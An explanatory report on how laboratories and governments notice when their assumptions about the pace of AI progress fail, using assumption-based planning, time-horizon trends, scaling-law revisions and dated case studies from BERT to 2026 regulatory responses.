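# How organizations detect that their planning assumptions about AI progress have broken

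## What is a planning assumption about AI progress, and when has it broken?

A planning assumption is a belief about the future that a plan depends on, whether or not anyone has written it down. Many of the multi-year plans that companies, governments and laboratories make now depend on assumptions about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve. For example, a laboratory has to decide when its safeguards must be ready, and a legislature has to decide which AI models a law should cover. An assumption about AI progress breaks when progress turns out to be faster or slower than assumed. The organization then keeps working from a false belief until someone notices and acts.

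The idea comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), written at RAND, an American research institute, defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's present operations or plans. The definition deliberately includes no test of whether the assertion is true. US military doctrine, as quoted in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011), does separate known facts from suppositions. Dewar and colleagues thought this distinction treacherous because people easily mistake judgments for facts. Their example was "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which sounds like a fact although the number rests on indirect measurement. Most statements about what an AI model can do are similar, since they depend on someone choosing the tasks, running the tests and fitting a curve.

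### Measuring AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks soon reach saturation, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's error to its size and the computing power and data used to train it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing power per answer. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, to September 2024.

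A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, introduced the measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks, gave the tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve of success against human time for each model. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025, and it doubled about every seven months over the whole period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and is often misread to mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person does in that time.

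### Three plans and what they depend on

Laboratories schedule safety work against the models they expect to build. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for the company's safety work, in the hope that publicity will act as a "forcing function" on departments that have to cooperate. A schedule like this protects anyone only if the work is finished before the models that need it arrive. Google DeepMind has written its assumptions down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, lists five:

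- Developers will keep building frontier models, the most capable models of their time, within the current paradigm.
- AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
- The timing of very capable AI is uncertain.
- AI may speed up AI research itself.
- Abilities will not leap suddenly while computing power and research effort grow steadily.

The assumption about leaps lets the company put off work on some risks, because the company expects to see them coming.

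Lawmakers have a harder problem because they must describe models that do not yet exist. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold works as long as training computation tracks ability. Google DeepMind's plan cites experiments on game-playing systems in which researchers could use less computation in training and keep the same strength by using more during play. Where language models allow the same trade, a model below the threshold can match one above it.

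Suppose a company sells accounting software and expects that, for the next five years, its customers will find it cheaper to buy the program than to have AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) write one for them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and software vendors, extends METR's trend to the dates at which the horizon would reach a workday of 8 hours and a workyear of 2,000 hours. The second date comes about eight doublings after the first, which is 32 months if each doubling takes four months, or 56 months, almost the whole of the five-year plan, if each takes seven. The study rightly does not treat these dates as forecasts of when buyers will leave vendors. The company has made a separate assumption about how AI ability affects purchasing decisions, which may hold even if its assumption about pace fails.

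### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from current trends had become unreliable. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps for testing an existing plan.

Planners begin by finding the plan's assumptions, and the written ones are easy to find. To find the unstated ones, Dewar and colleagues advised looking at the choices in a plan and asking what sort of world would make each choice sensible. In a draft of future Army doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had failed to anticipate or had "forgotten" they were making.

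The next step is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require the plan to change substantially, so an assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies, but its assumption that they would be there was not load-bearing, because its operations would have been the same without them. Google DeepMind applies a similar test to its plan's assumption about the current paradigm. If progress stalled, much of the company's research would lose its relevance, but the danger would shrink too. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, the company would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

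An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the plan's time span would break it. Dewar and colleagues deliberately set a low bar for "plausible". They pointed out that the disappearance of the military threat in Europe was the kind of unlikely event that planners dismiss.

For each remaining assumption, planners choose signposts, which are observable events or measurements that would show the assumption to be failing. Signposts should be unambiguous, but few are. Dewar and colleagues tried to find one for the assumption that the United States would remain the world's policeman, and concluded that even United Nations intervention in seven consecutive conflicts might not settle whether the assumption had failed. A record score on one benchmark is similarly ambiguous. A signpost only provides information, but an organization can also require a response to it, either a review of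 the plan (a reassessment trigger) or a step fixed in advance (an action trigger).

In the remaining steps, planners prepare shaping actions to help keep an assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails. Dewar gives the example of driving to dinner in an unreliable car, where repairing the car is shaping and arranging to borrow the neighbor's is hedging. A laboratory that moves engineers onto a safeguard that is behind schedule is shaping. The AI Act contains a hedge because it lets the European Commission change the computation threshold without a new law.

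Evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues conceded that they could not prove a planning method's worth in the short term, so they judged it by whether planners found it useful. Dewar later offered cases from RAND's own practice as evidence. In one, a manufacturer learned through the method in late 2000 that its plans assumed the boom would never end. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn, so it was not well prepared, though it was less surprised than it might have been.

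### Changes in level, pace and source

A regime change is a lasting change in the level, pace or source of AI progress, as opposed to one surprising result. When the level changes, ability jumps and then grows at its old rate. A change of pace alters that rate. A change of source may not show on a chart of ability for a while, because developers are getting similar gains from somewhere new, such as computation used to answer questions instead of to train models.

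Each can also go in the slower direction. The level would drop if a government barred the strongest models and users had to fall back on older ones. Pace would slow if computing power became harder to add. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. The model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through software alone. A source of progress can also run out, as training data might, with no equally productive source to replace it.

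Whether a change in how AI advances breaks a planning assumption depends on the plan. Google DeepMind's assumption about the current paradigm still held after reasoning models arrived, because its definition of the paradigm includes computation spent on search while a model is answering. Reasoning models do weaken a law that counts only training computation.

These kinds of change are hard to tell apart early. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend, but a single model above the trend could reflect a jump in level, a faster pace or chance. The most visible new method also does not always explain a period of faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) dates the change of pace to April 2024, months before o1. A true paradigm shift would be even harder to plan for because such shifts are inherently unpredictable, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

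### Seven months against four

Suppose a laboratory plans for time horizons to double every 7 months, but they double every 4 months from the start of the plan. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. After 24 months, the laboratory expects horizons to have grown by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, but they have grown by a factor of 2^(24/4), or 64. If the best model started with a horizon of one hour, the laboratory has prepared for a horizon of about 11 hours when the actual horizon is 64 hours.

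| Months elapsed | Growth in the plan | Growth in reality | Reality divided by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 64 | 5.9 |

The laboratory did not expect a 64-fold rise until month 42, so it has lost 18 months of preparation. A laboratory that made the opposite error, planning for a doubling every four months when doubling actually took seven, would have hired and built for 64-fold growth but seen 11-fold growth.

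*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One researcher at a frontier laboratory assumed a four-month doubling time "for my own planning purposes" and estimated that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. Five doublings would take 20 months at that pace, or 35 months if each took seven months.

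### Four dates and two delays

In the table's early rows, the gap is small and the estimate for any single model has wide error bars, so it would be unfair to blame the laboratory for missing the change in month 3. Judging whether an organization was slow requires four dates: when the change began, when evidence of it became available, when the organization accepted it, and when the organization acted. Recognition delay is the time from available evidence to acceptance, and response delay is the time from acceptance to the first substantial action.

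Suppose that in the example, evidence became available in month 9, the laboratory's leaders accepted it in month 15, and they reassigned staff in month 18. The recognition delay is then six months and the response delay is three months. Over those nine months, the gap between reality and the plan grew from about twofold to almost fourfold. The first nine months count toward neither delay because there was no evidence yet, and only better measurement could have shortened that period.

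In real cases, the start of a change is usually an estimate that someone makes later by fitting lines to data, and it depends on the choice of measure and on which event counts. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its public announcement, but Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4.

The date on which evidence became available depends on who could see it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which abilities grow fast inside laboratories while outsiders see little until a model is deployed. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A laboratory and its regulator may therefore need different evidence dates for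 the same change. Public measurement adds further delay, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. METR also skips some models and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Individuals sometimes record when they change their minds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. Organizations rarely leave such clear records, and even their leaders' statements can be hard to interpret. In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* that when officials negotiated the EU's current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected this in 2026. More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the claim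 as hype. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that progress was outpacing older forecasts. It is unclear which of these two beliefs the Commission had accepted.

The speech also shows why an organization may act long after it accepts that an assumption has broken. According to von der Leyen, 90 percent of the budget was allocated from the start, so most of any response had to wait for the next budget. In other cases, it is hard to decide what counts as a response. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that the company revised its safety roadmap on April 2, 2026. The company made the revision because it had met two of its goals, so anyone who mistook it for a reaction to faster progress would get the date of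 that reaction wrong.

Hindsight distorts all of this, especially the date when evidence became available. Someone who knows how events turned out can nearly always find an early sign and will tend to count from that date, which makes the organization look slower than it was. Dewar opens with a group of American officers who met in 1940 to think up possible causes of war. One suggested that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air, and the others dismissed the idea. It now looks like a missed warning partly because nobody retells the suggestions that came to nothing. Success stories have the same flaw. Dewar and colleagues recount how planners at the oil company Shell, watching for a political opening in the Soviet Union, listed several possible reform leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, but the story leaves out the other names. Memory can also err in the organization's favor,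 when leaders recall being persuaded earlier than they were.

The best protection is to set the rule for dating evidence before looking at the case. An analyst might count evidence as available on the first day that a named test, run only on data public at the time, would have crossed a stated threshold. The analyst then has to run the same test on years when no assumption broke and count the false alarms.

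## How long did AI laboratories take to notice earlier changes?

Four changes since 2017 are documented well enough to be dated. Researchers found that models improve predictably as they get larger, and later that laboratories had been dividing computing power badly between model size and training data. The release of ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to talk to a language model, and reasoning models provided a new source of progress. This section treats evidence of each change as available from the day someone published a measurement or released a working system that contradicted the old assumption.

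Laboratories rarely record when they accepted a change, so the best substitute is usually the date of the first model they built on the new belief. That date is only the latest they could have accepted the change, and the delay before it includes both the time they took to notice the change and the time they took to respond.

### Scaling

In 2017, researchers widely believed that more data and larger models would help, but they could not predict by how much. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, set out to measure it at the Chinese company Baidu. They took leading models for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, trained them on larger and larger slices of the same data, and looked for the best model size for each slice. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

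error = k × m^(−b)

Here m is the amount of training data, k depends on the problem, and b sets how fast the error falls. For translation, b was about 0.128, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 8 percent. Better model designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues pointed out that developers could use such curves to project the computing power needed for a given accuracy.

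Measuring every laboratory's delay from December 2017 would be harsh, because each of Baidu's models did only one task. A steady fall in translation errors gives little reason to expect a single model that also answers questions and does arithmetic.

Microsoft provides one of the few dated records of a company changing its mind. Google published BERT, a language model, in October 2018. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates a four-page email about OpenAI. Scott was "very, very worried" about rivals' progress (Confino, 2024). He admitted he had been wrong to dismiss the same rivals while they were competing at games. Trying to copy BERT had changed his mind. According to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*, Microsoft needed about six months to train its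 own version, even with Google's design to work from, because its infrastructure was inadequate. Microsoft thus took about eight months from BERT's publication to recognize the change and about one more to respond, announcing a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in July 2019. Outsiders can date these events only because the email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

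In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the curves at OpenAI. It reported power laws linking a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its training data and its training computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, a small but dependable gain, and OpenAI bet on the trend continuing. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic with no further training.

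GPT-3's abilities surprised even specialists. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about the model, records that participants found it remarkable that these abilities came from scale alone. Scaling curves had predicted a lower loss, but not what a model with that loss would be able to do.

### Seven months and twenty-three months

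In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study carried out mostly in 2022, Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 openly. These catch-up times include any delay in recognizing the change, but also time that had nothing to do with noticing it.

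Of the two figures, DeepMind's is closer to a recognition delay. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed, but had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictable the gains from scale were. DeepMind trained Gopher over 920 hours in November and December 2020, so it must have accepted the case for a model of that size within about five months of GPT-3's publication. But acceptance was gradual. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, later recalled that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

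The delay also depends on the starting date. DeepMind's delay was seven months if counted from GPT-3, 11 months from OpenAI's scaling laws paper, or three years from Baidu's paper.

Withheld publication distorts both the start and end dates used to measure how long a laboratory took to notice a change. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so anyone who relied on the paper would have put DeepMind's delay at 19 months after the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind held the Gopher paper back for nine months after allowing for the time needed to prepare it, and that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, in both cases partly to slow the spread of a powerful model. OpenAI's own staff therefore had the evidence well before May 2020.

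At Meta, money and expertise mattered more. Cottier found that the main obstacle for most developers was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of skilled people. He estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million), and that the computing for Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.7 million. The sevenfold drop came partly from better chips. A laboratory that accepted the importance of scale as soon as GPT-3 appeared might still have had good reason to wait for the price to fall.

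Engineering trouble explains only part of the delay. *OPT* (2022) describes a run on 992 processors in which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Cottier estimates that the lack of open-source training code delayed Meta by about two weeks. Well over a year remains unexplained. Meta may have been short of hardware or people, or may have had other priorities, but the public record doesn't show which. Nine comparable models preceded OPT-175B, so Meta was not the second developer to reach GPT-3's level. The 23 months measure the time until there was a declared copy of GPT-3 whose weights researchers could request.

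Cottier acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain, and many of the estimates span an order of magnitude. The study took roughly 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Its finding that laboratories differed in what they lacked is more reliable than any single figure.

### Chinchilla

OpenAI's scaling laws also contained a recommendation that turned out to be wrong. Training computation, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computation must therefore choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as only C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model more than five times larger and use less than twice the data.

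Developers followed the spirit of this advice and let the data hardly grow at all.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the computation and varied the model's size. The loss traced a valley, high for models that were too small to learn enough and high again for models so large that the budget ran out before they had read enough. The lowest point gave the best size for that budget.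 They also fitted all the results to a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model on a fixed compute budget must train on less data, which lowers the second term but raises the third. The loss is lowest where these effects balance, at an N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below OpenAI's 0.73.

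Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 percent, and it beat Gopher on nearly every other test. They acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at full scale. Later work has supported their main point, although Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fit of the formula was faulty and its error bars were implausibly narrow. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), DeepMind's researchers acknowledged the mistake, and the corrected fit agreed better with their other two methods.

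The old recommendation had stood for 26 months, though a hint of the error was in print from the start. Kaplan and colleagues noted that Baidu's team had found data needs growing faster than model size, while their own results showed data needs growing more slowly. Baidu's team had studied a somewhat different question, how large a model must be to fit a given amount of data, so the disagreement was a reason to check the recommendation but did not refute it. Checking was feasible, since the largest of DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments each used 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 took.

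*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* argues that any team working under the conditions of 2020 would have drawn the same biased curve. That helps excuse the original measurement, but it is a weaker excuse for the two years in which nobody publicly corrected it. Diogo Almeida, who was optimizing language models at OpenAI at the time, has admitted missing the problem too.

Developers probably took so long to notice the mistake because each larger model set new records, which left them no disappointing result to explain. The same money would have bought a better model, but they had no such model for comparison. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind's recipe cuts the cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third.

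Explaining the error took even longer. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to how OpenAI lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result and found that the learning rate schedule was not essential to explaining the error. They traced the discrepancy with Chinchilla to uncounted computation in the model's last layer, a warm-up period of the wrong length, and optimizer settings that should have varied with model size. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of it to OpenAI leaving some parameters out of its count and working with small models. Laboratories did not have to wait for an explanation, because Chinchilla had already shown which recipe worked better.

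Training practice changed within about a year of DeepMind's paper. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, and Meta's OPT-175B, released in May, were still trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, but both laboratories had trained them before they could have read the paper. In February 2023 Meta published LLaMA, whose largest version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 for each of its 65 billion parameters. OpenAI may have changed earlier. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a post written a week after DeepMind's paper, said that the result matched OpenAI's decisions over the previous year or so, although this was inferred from outside the company.

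Developers then deliberately departed from the new rule. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing the loss on a fixed training budget, and that a small model with far more training is cheaper to run afterward. Meta had started to count the cost of serving users, so its distance from DeepMind's ratio does not show that it had missed the lesson.

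### ChatGPT

OpenAI discovered that it had underestimated public demand for ChatGPT only after releasing it on November 30, 2022. The company had misjudged people more than the technology. It had finished training the underlying series of models early that year, and outside developers could already pay to use close relatives of the chatbot. OpenAI called the release a research preview, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. In interviews with Will Douglas Heaven for MIT Technology Review in March 2023, its makers said the reception had surprised them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expected the chatbot to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

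Google had comparable technology and had presented its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of LaMDA's engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year after failing to persuade the company to release a chatbot. At a staff meeting in December 2022, according to CNBC, chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told employees that Google had similar abilities but would suffer more damage to its reputation if a chatbot gave false answers. The New York Times reported on December 21 that management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had reassigned teams to AI products.

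Google therefore took at most three weeks to notice the change. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, almost 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

Google's delay would be more than a year if it were counted from 2021, when its engineers were pressing for a release. But the engineers were relying on an unmeasured belief about demand, and the company's fear of errors was reasonable, since Bard's answer in an early advertisement contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. In October 2025 Pichai said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, and that in 2022 its product still had too many problems. As chief executive, he has an incentive to remember events that way. Reports from December 2022 support his claim about caution, but nothing public from that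 time confirms a planned launch.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, with charts showing that the model's score on a mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more computation per answer. Any laboratory that expected progress to come mainly from larger training runs now had public evidence of another source. OpenAI kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

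Rivals still followed quickly. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on November 20, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on December 19. On January 20, 2025, a week before investors became alarmed, DeepSeek published R1, with downloadable weights and an account of its training. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24. DeepSeek took two months to follow if its preview counts as an equivalent, or four if only R1 does, since R1 roughly matched the full version of o1.

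These laboratories had earlier work to build on in September. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, and researchers at Google DeepMind had co-written a paper on using more computation per answer a month before o1 appeared. Reuters had reported on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI as early as November 2023. The rule used here does not count time from rumors, but they may have led some laboratories to begin early. The release of o1 proved that the approach worked in a frontier model, which probably made it easier to justify moving staff and computing power.

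Adopting the change was also cheap. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, on top of a base model it had already trained for around $6 million. The five months Anthropic took are weak evidence of when it accepted the change, because it chose to build a single model that could either answer at once or reason first.

### What separated the quick from the slow

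| Evidence | Laboratory | Accepted | First visible result | Months from evidence to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, October 2018 | Microsoft | June 2019 | Investment in OpenAI, July 2019 | 9 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind | By about October 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta | Unknown | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | Meta | Unknown | LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 |
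| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google | December 2022 | Bard, March 2023 | 4 |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek | Unknown | Preview of R1, November 2024 | 2 |
| o1, September 2024 | Google | Unknown | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 3 |
| o1, September 2024 | Anthropic | Unknown | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 |

Laboratories moved fastest when a rival released something they could try and they already had most of what they needed to match it. Google had LaMDA when ChatGPT appeared, and DeepSeek had a base model and an algorithm when o1 appeared. Published scaling curves had much less effect. Baidu's paper and OpenAI's scaling laws were both public before GPT-3, but according to Cottier, Google and DeepMind were not persuaded until they saw GPT-3 itself.

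The delays also shrank over time, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. By 2024 more laboratories were competing, they had far more money, and they had seen the consequences of responding late to GPT-3. The table includes only changes that proved important, so it can't show how often laboratories rushed to follow a rival's result that turned out not to matter.

The table omits the longest delay, the 26 months before Chinchilla. During that time, no rival's product revealed the error in OpenAI's advice, because every laboratory that followed the advice was making the same mistake and still getting better models. Laboratories cannot discover that an assumption is wrong by watching competitors who all share it. A laboratory could have found this error only by repeating the experiments behind the assumption while its results were still good.

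## How long did governments take to notice?

Governments learn about most AI progress from the companies that produce it, and must then act through legislatures and agencies. Their changes of mind are often easier to date than a laboratory's, because official drafts carry dates. Comparing successive versions of a law shows when lawmakers first mentioned a kind of model and when they first attached duties to it.

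### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The European Commission set out its approach to regulating AI in a white paper in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. Its proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, and still focused on risky uses. The strictest duties applied to systems with certain intended purposes, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. GPT-3 had no single intended purpose, and the proposal contained no rules for models like it. The Commission came closest in a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force), where it asked suppliers of "pre-trained models", among others, to cooperate with the companies that built products on them.

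Later drafts added the rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate under a rotating presidency, both amend Commission proposals.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose models | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None | 11 |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Named them, but exempted them unless someone gave them a purpose that the law covered | 18 |
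| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Duties for those that could serve high-risk uses | 23 |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Kept these duties, but left the details to a later act | 30 |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all "foundation models", whatever their use | 37 |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all, and stricter ones for the most capable | 42 |
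| August 2025 | Duties begin to apply | As agreed | 62 |

ChatGPT caught the European Union only partly unprepared. The member states' ambassadors settled the Council's text on November 18, 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so governments had already accepted that general-purpose models needed rules. But those rules were weak, because a developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Parliament's much stronger text came six and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

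Acceptance also wavered. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for these models with codes of conduct. The final agreement kept the duties and used the computation threshold as a way to identify the most capable models.

If the French draft marks when the EU accepted the change, acceptance took 23 months and putting duties into effect took another 39. That date favors the EU, because a presidency's draft commits nobody else. Even so, most of the 62 months went to negotiating the law and giving companies time to prepare. The negotiators reached their agreement before any reasoning model existed, and o1 had been out for almost eleven months by the time the duties applied.

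### Statements, new bodies and binding rules after ChatGPT

Britain published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, but ministers had begun the work before ChatGPT, and the paper left AI to existing regulators and proposed no immediate legislation. The first substantial British response was a taskforce on foundation models, which the government announced on April 24 with £100 million in funding. Money and staff are better evidence of acceptance than a statement, so Britain probably took under five months after ChatGPT to recognize the change. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Britain has not passed a binding law for frontier developers.

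The United States published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but Congress had ordered it two years earlier. In May the White House summoned the chief executives of leading AI companies to a meeting, and in July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments. On October 30, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make developers report on models above a computation threshold and share their safety test results. By late January 2024 the department was requiring these reports. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 as authority for the order, so he did not have to wait for Congress.

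Other governments moved faster with binding measures. Four months after ChatGPT appeared, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, so the company blocked the service there for about a month. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect in August. Italy acted under existing privacy law over concerns about personal data, so its speed is weak evidence that officials had noticed a change in what AI could do.

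*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and with it the American reporting duty, within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Companies could still share test results voluntarily, but the government could no longer require them to.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The company gave selected organizations access so they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A government that had planned on the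 trend would have expected the same skill at exploiting flaws around November 2026.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release.

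The order came about two months after Anthropic's announcement, but it may not have been a response to Mythos Preview alone. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says commentators presented it as the result of "months of debate" inside the administration. If they were right, some officials accepted the need for oversight before April. They already had public evidence in February, when the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. Officials may also have seen private evidence. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

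The government soon went beyond voluntary submission. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it ended everyone's access until July 1. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that under government pressure it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted.

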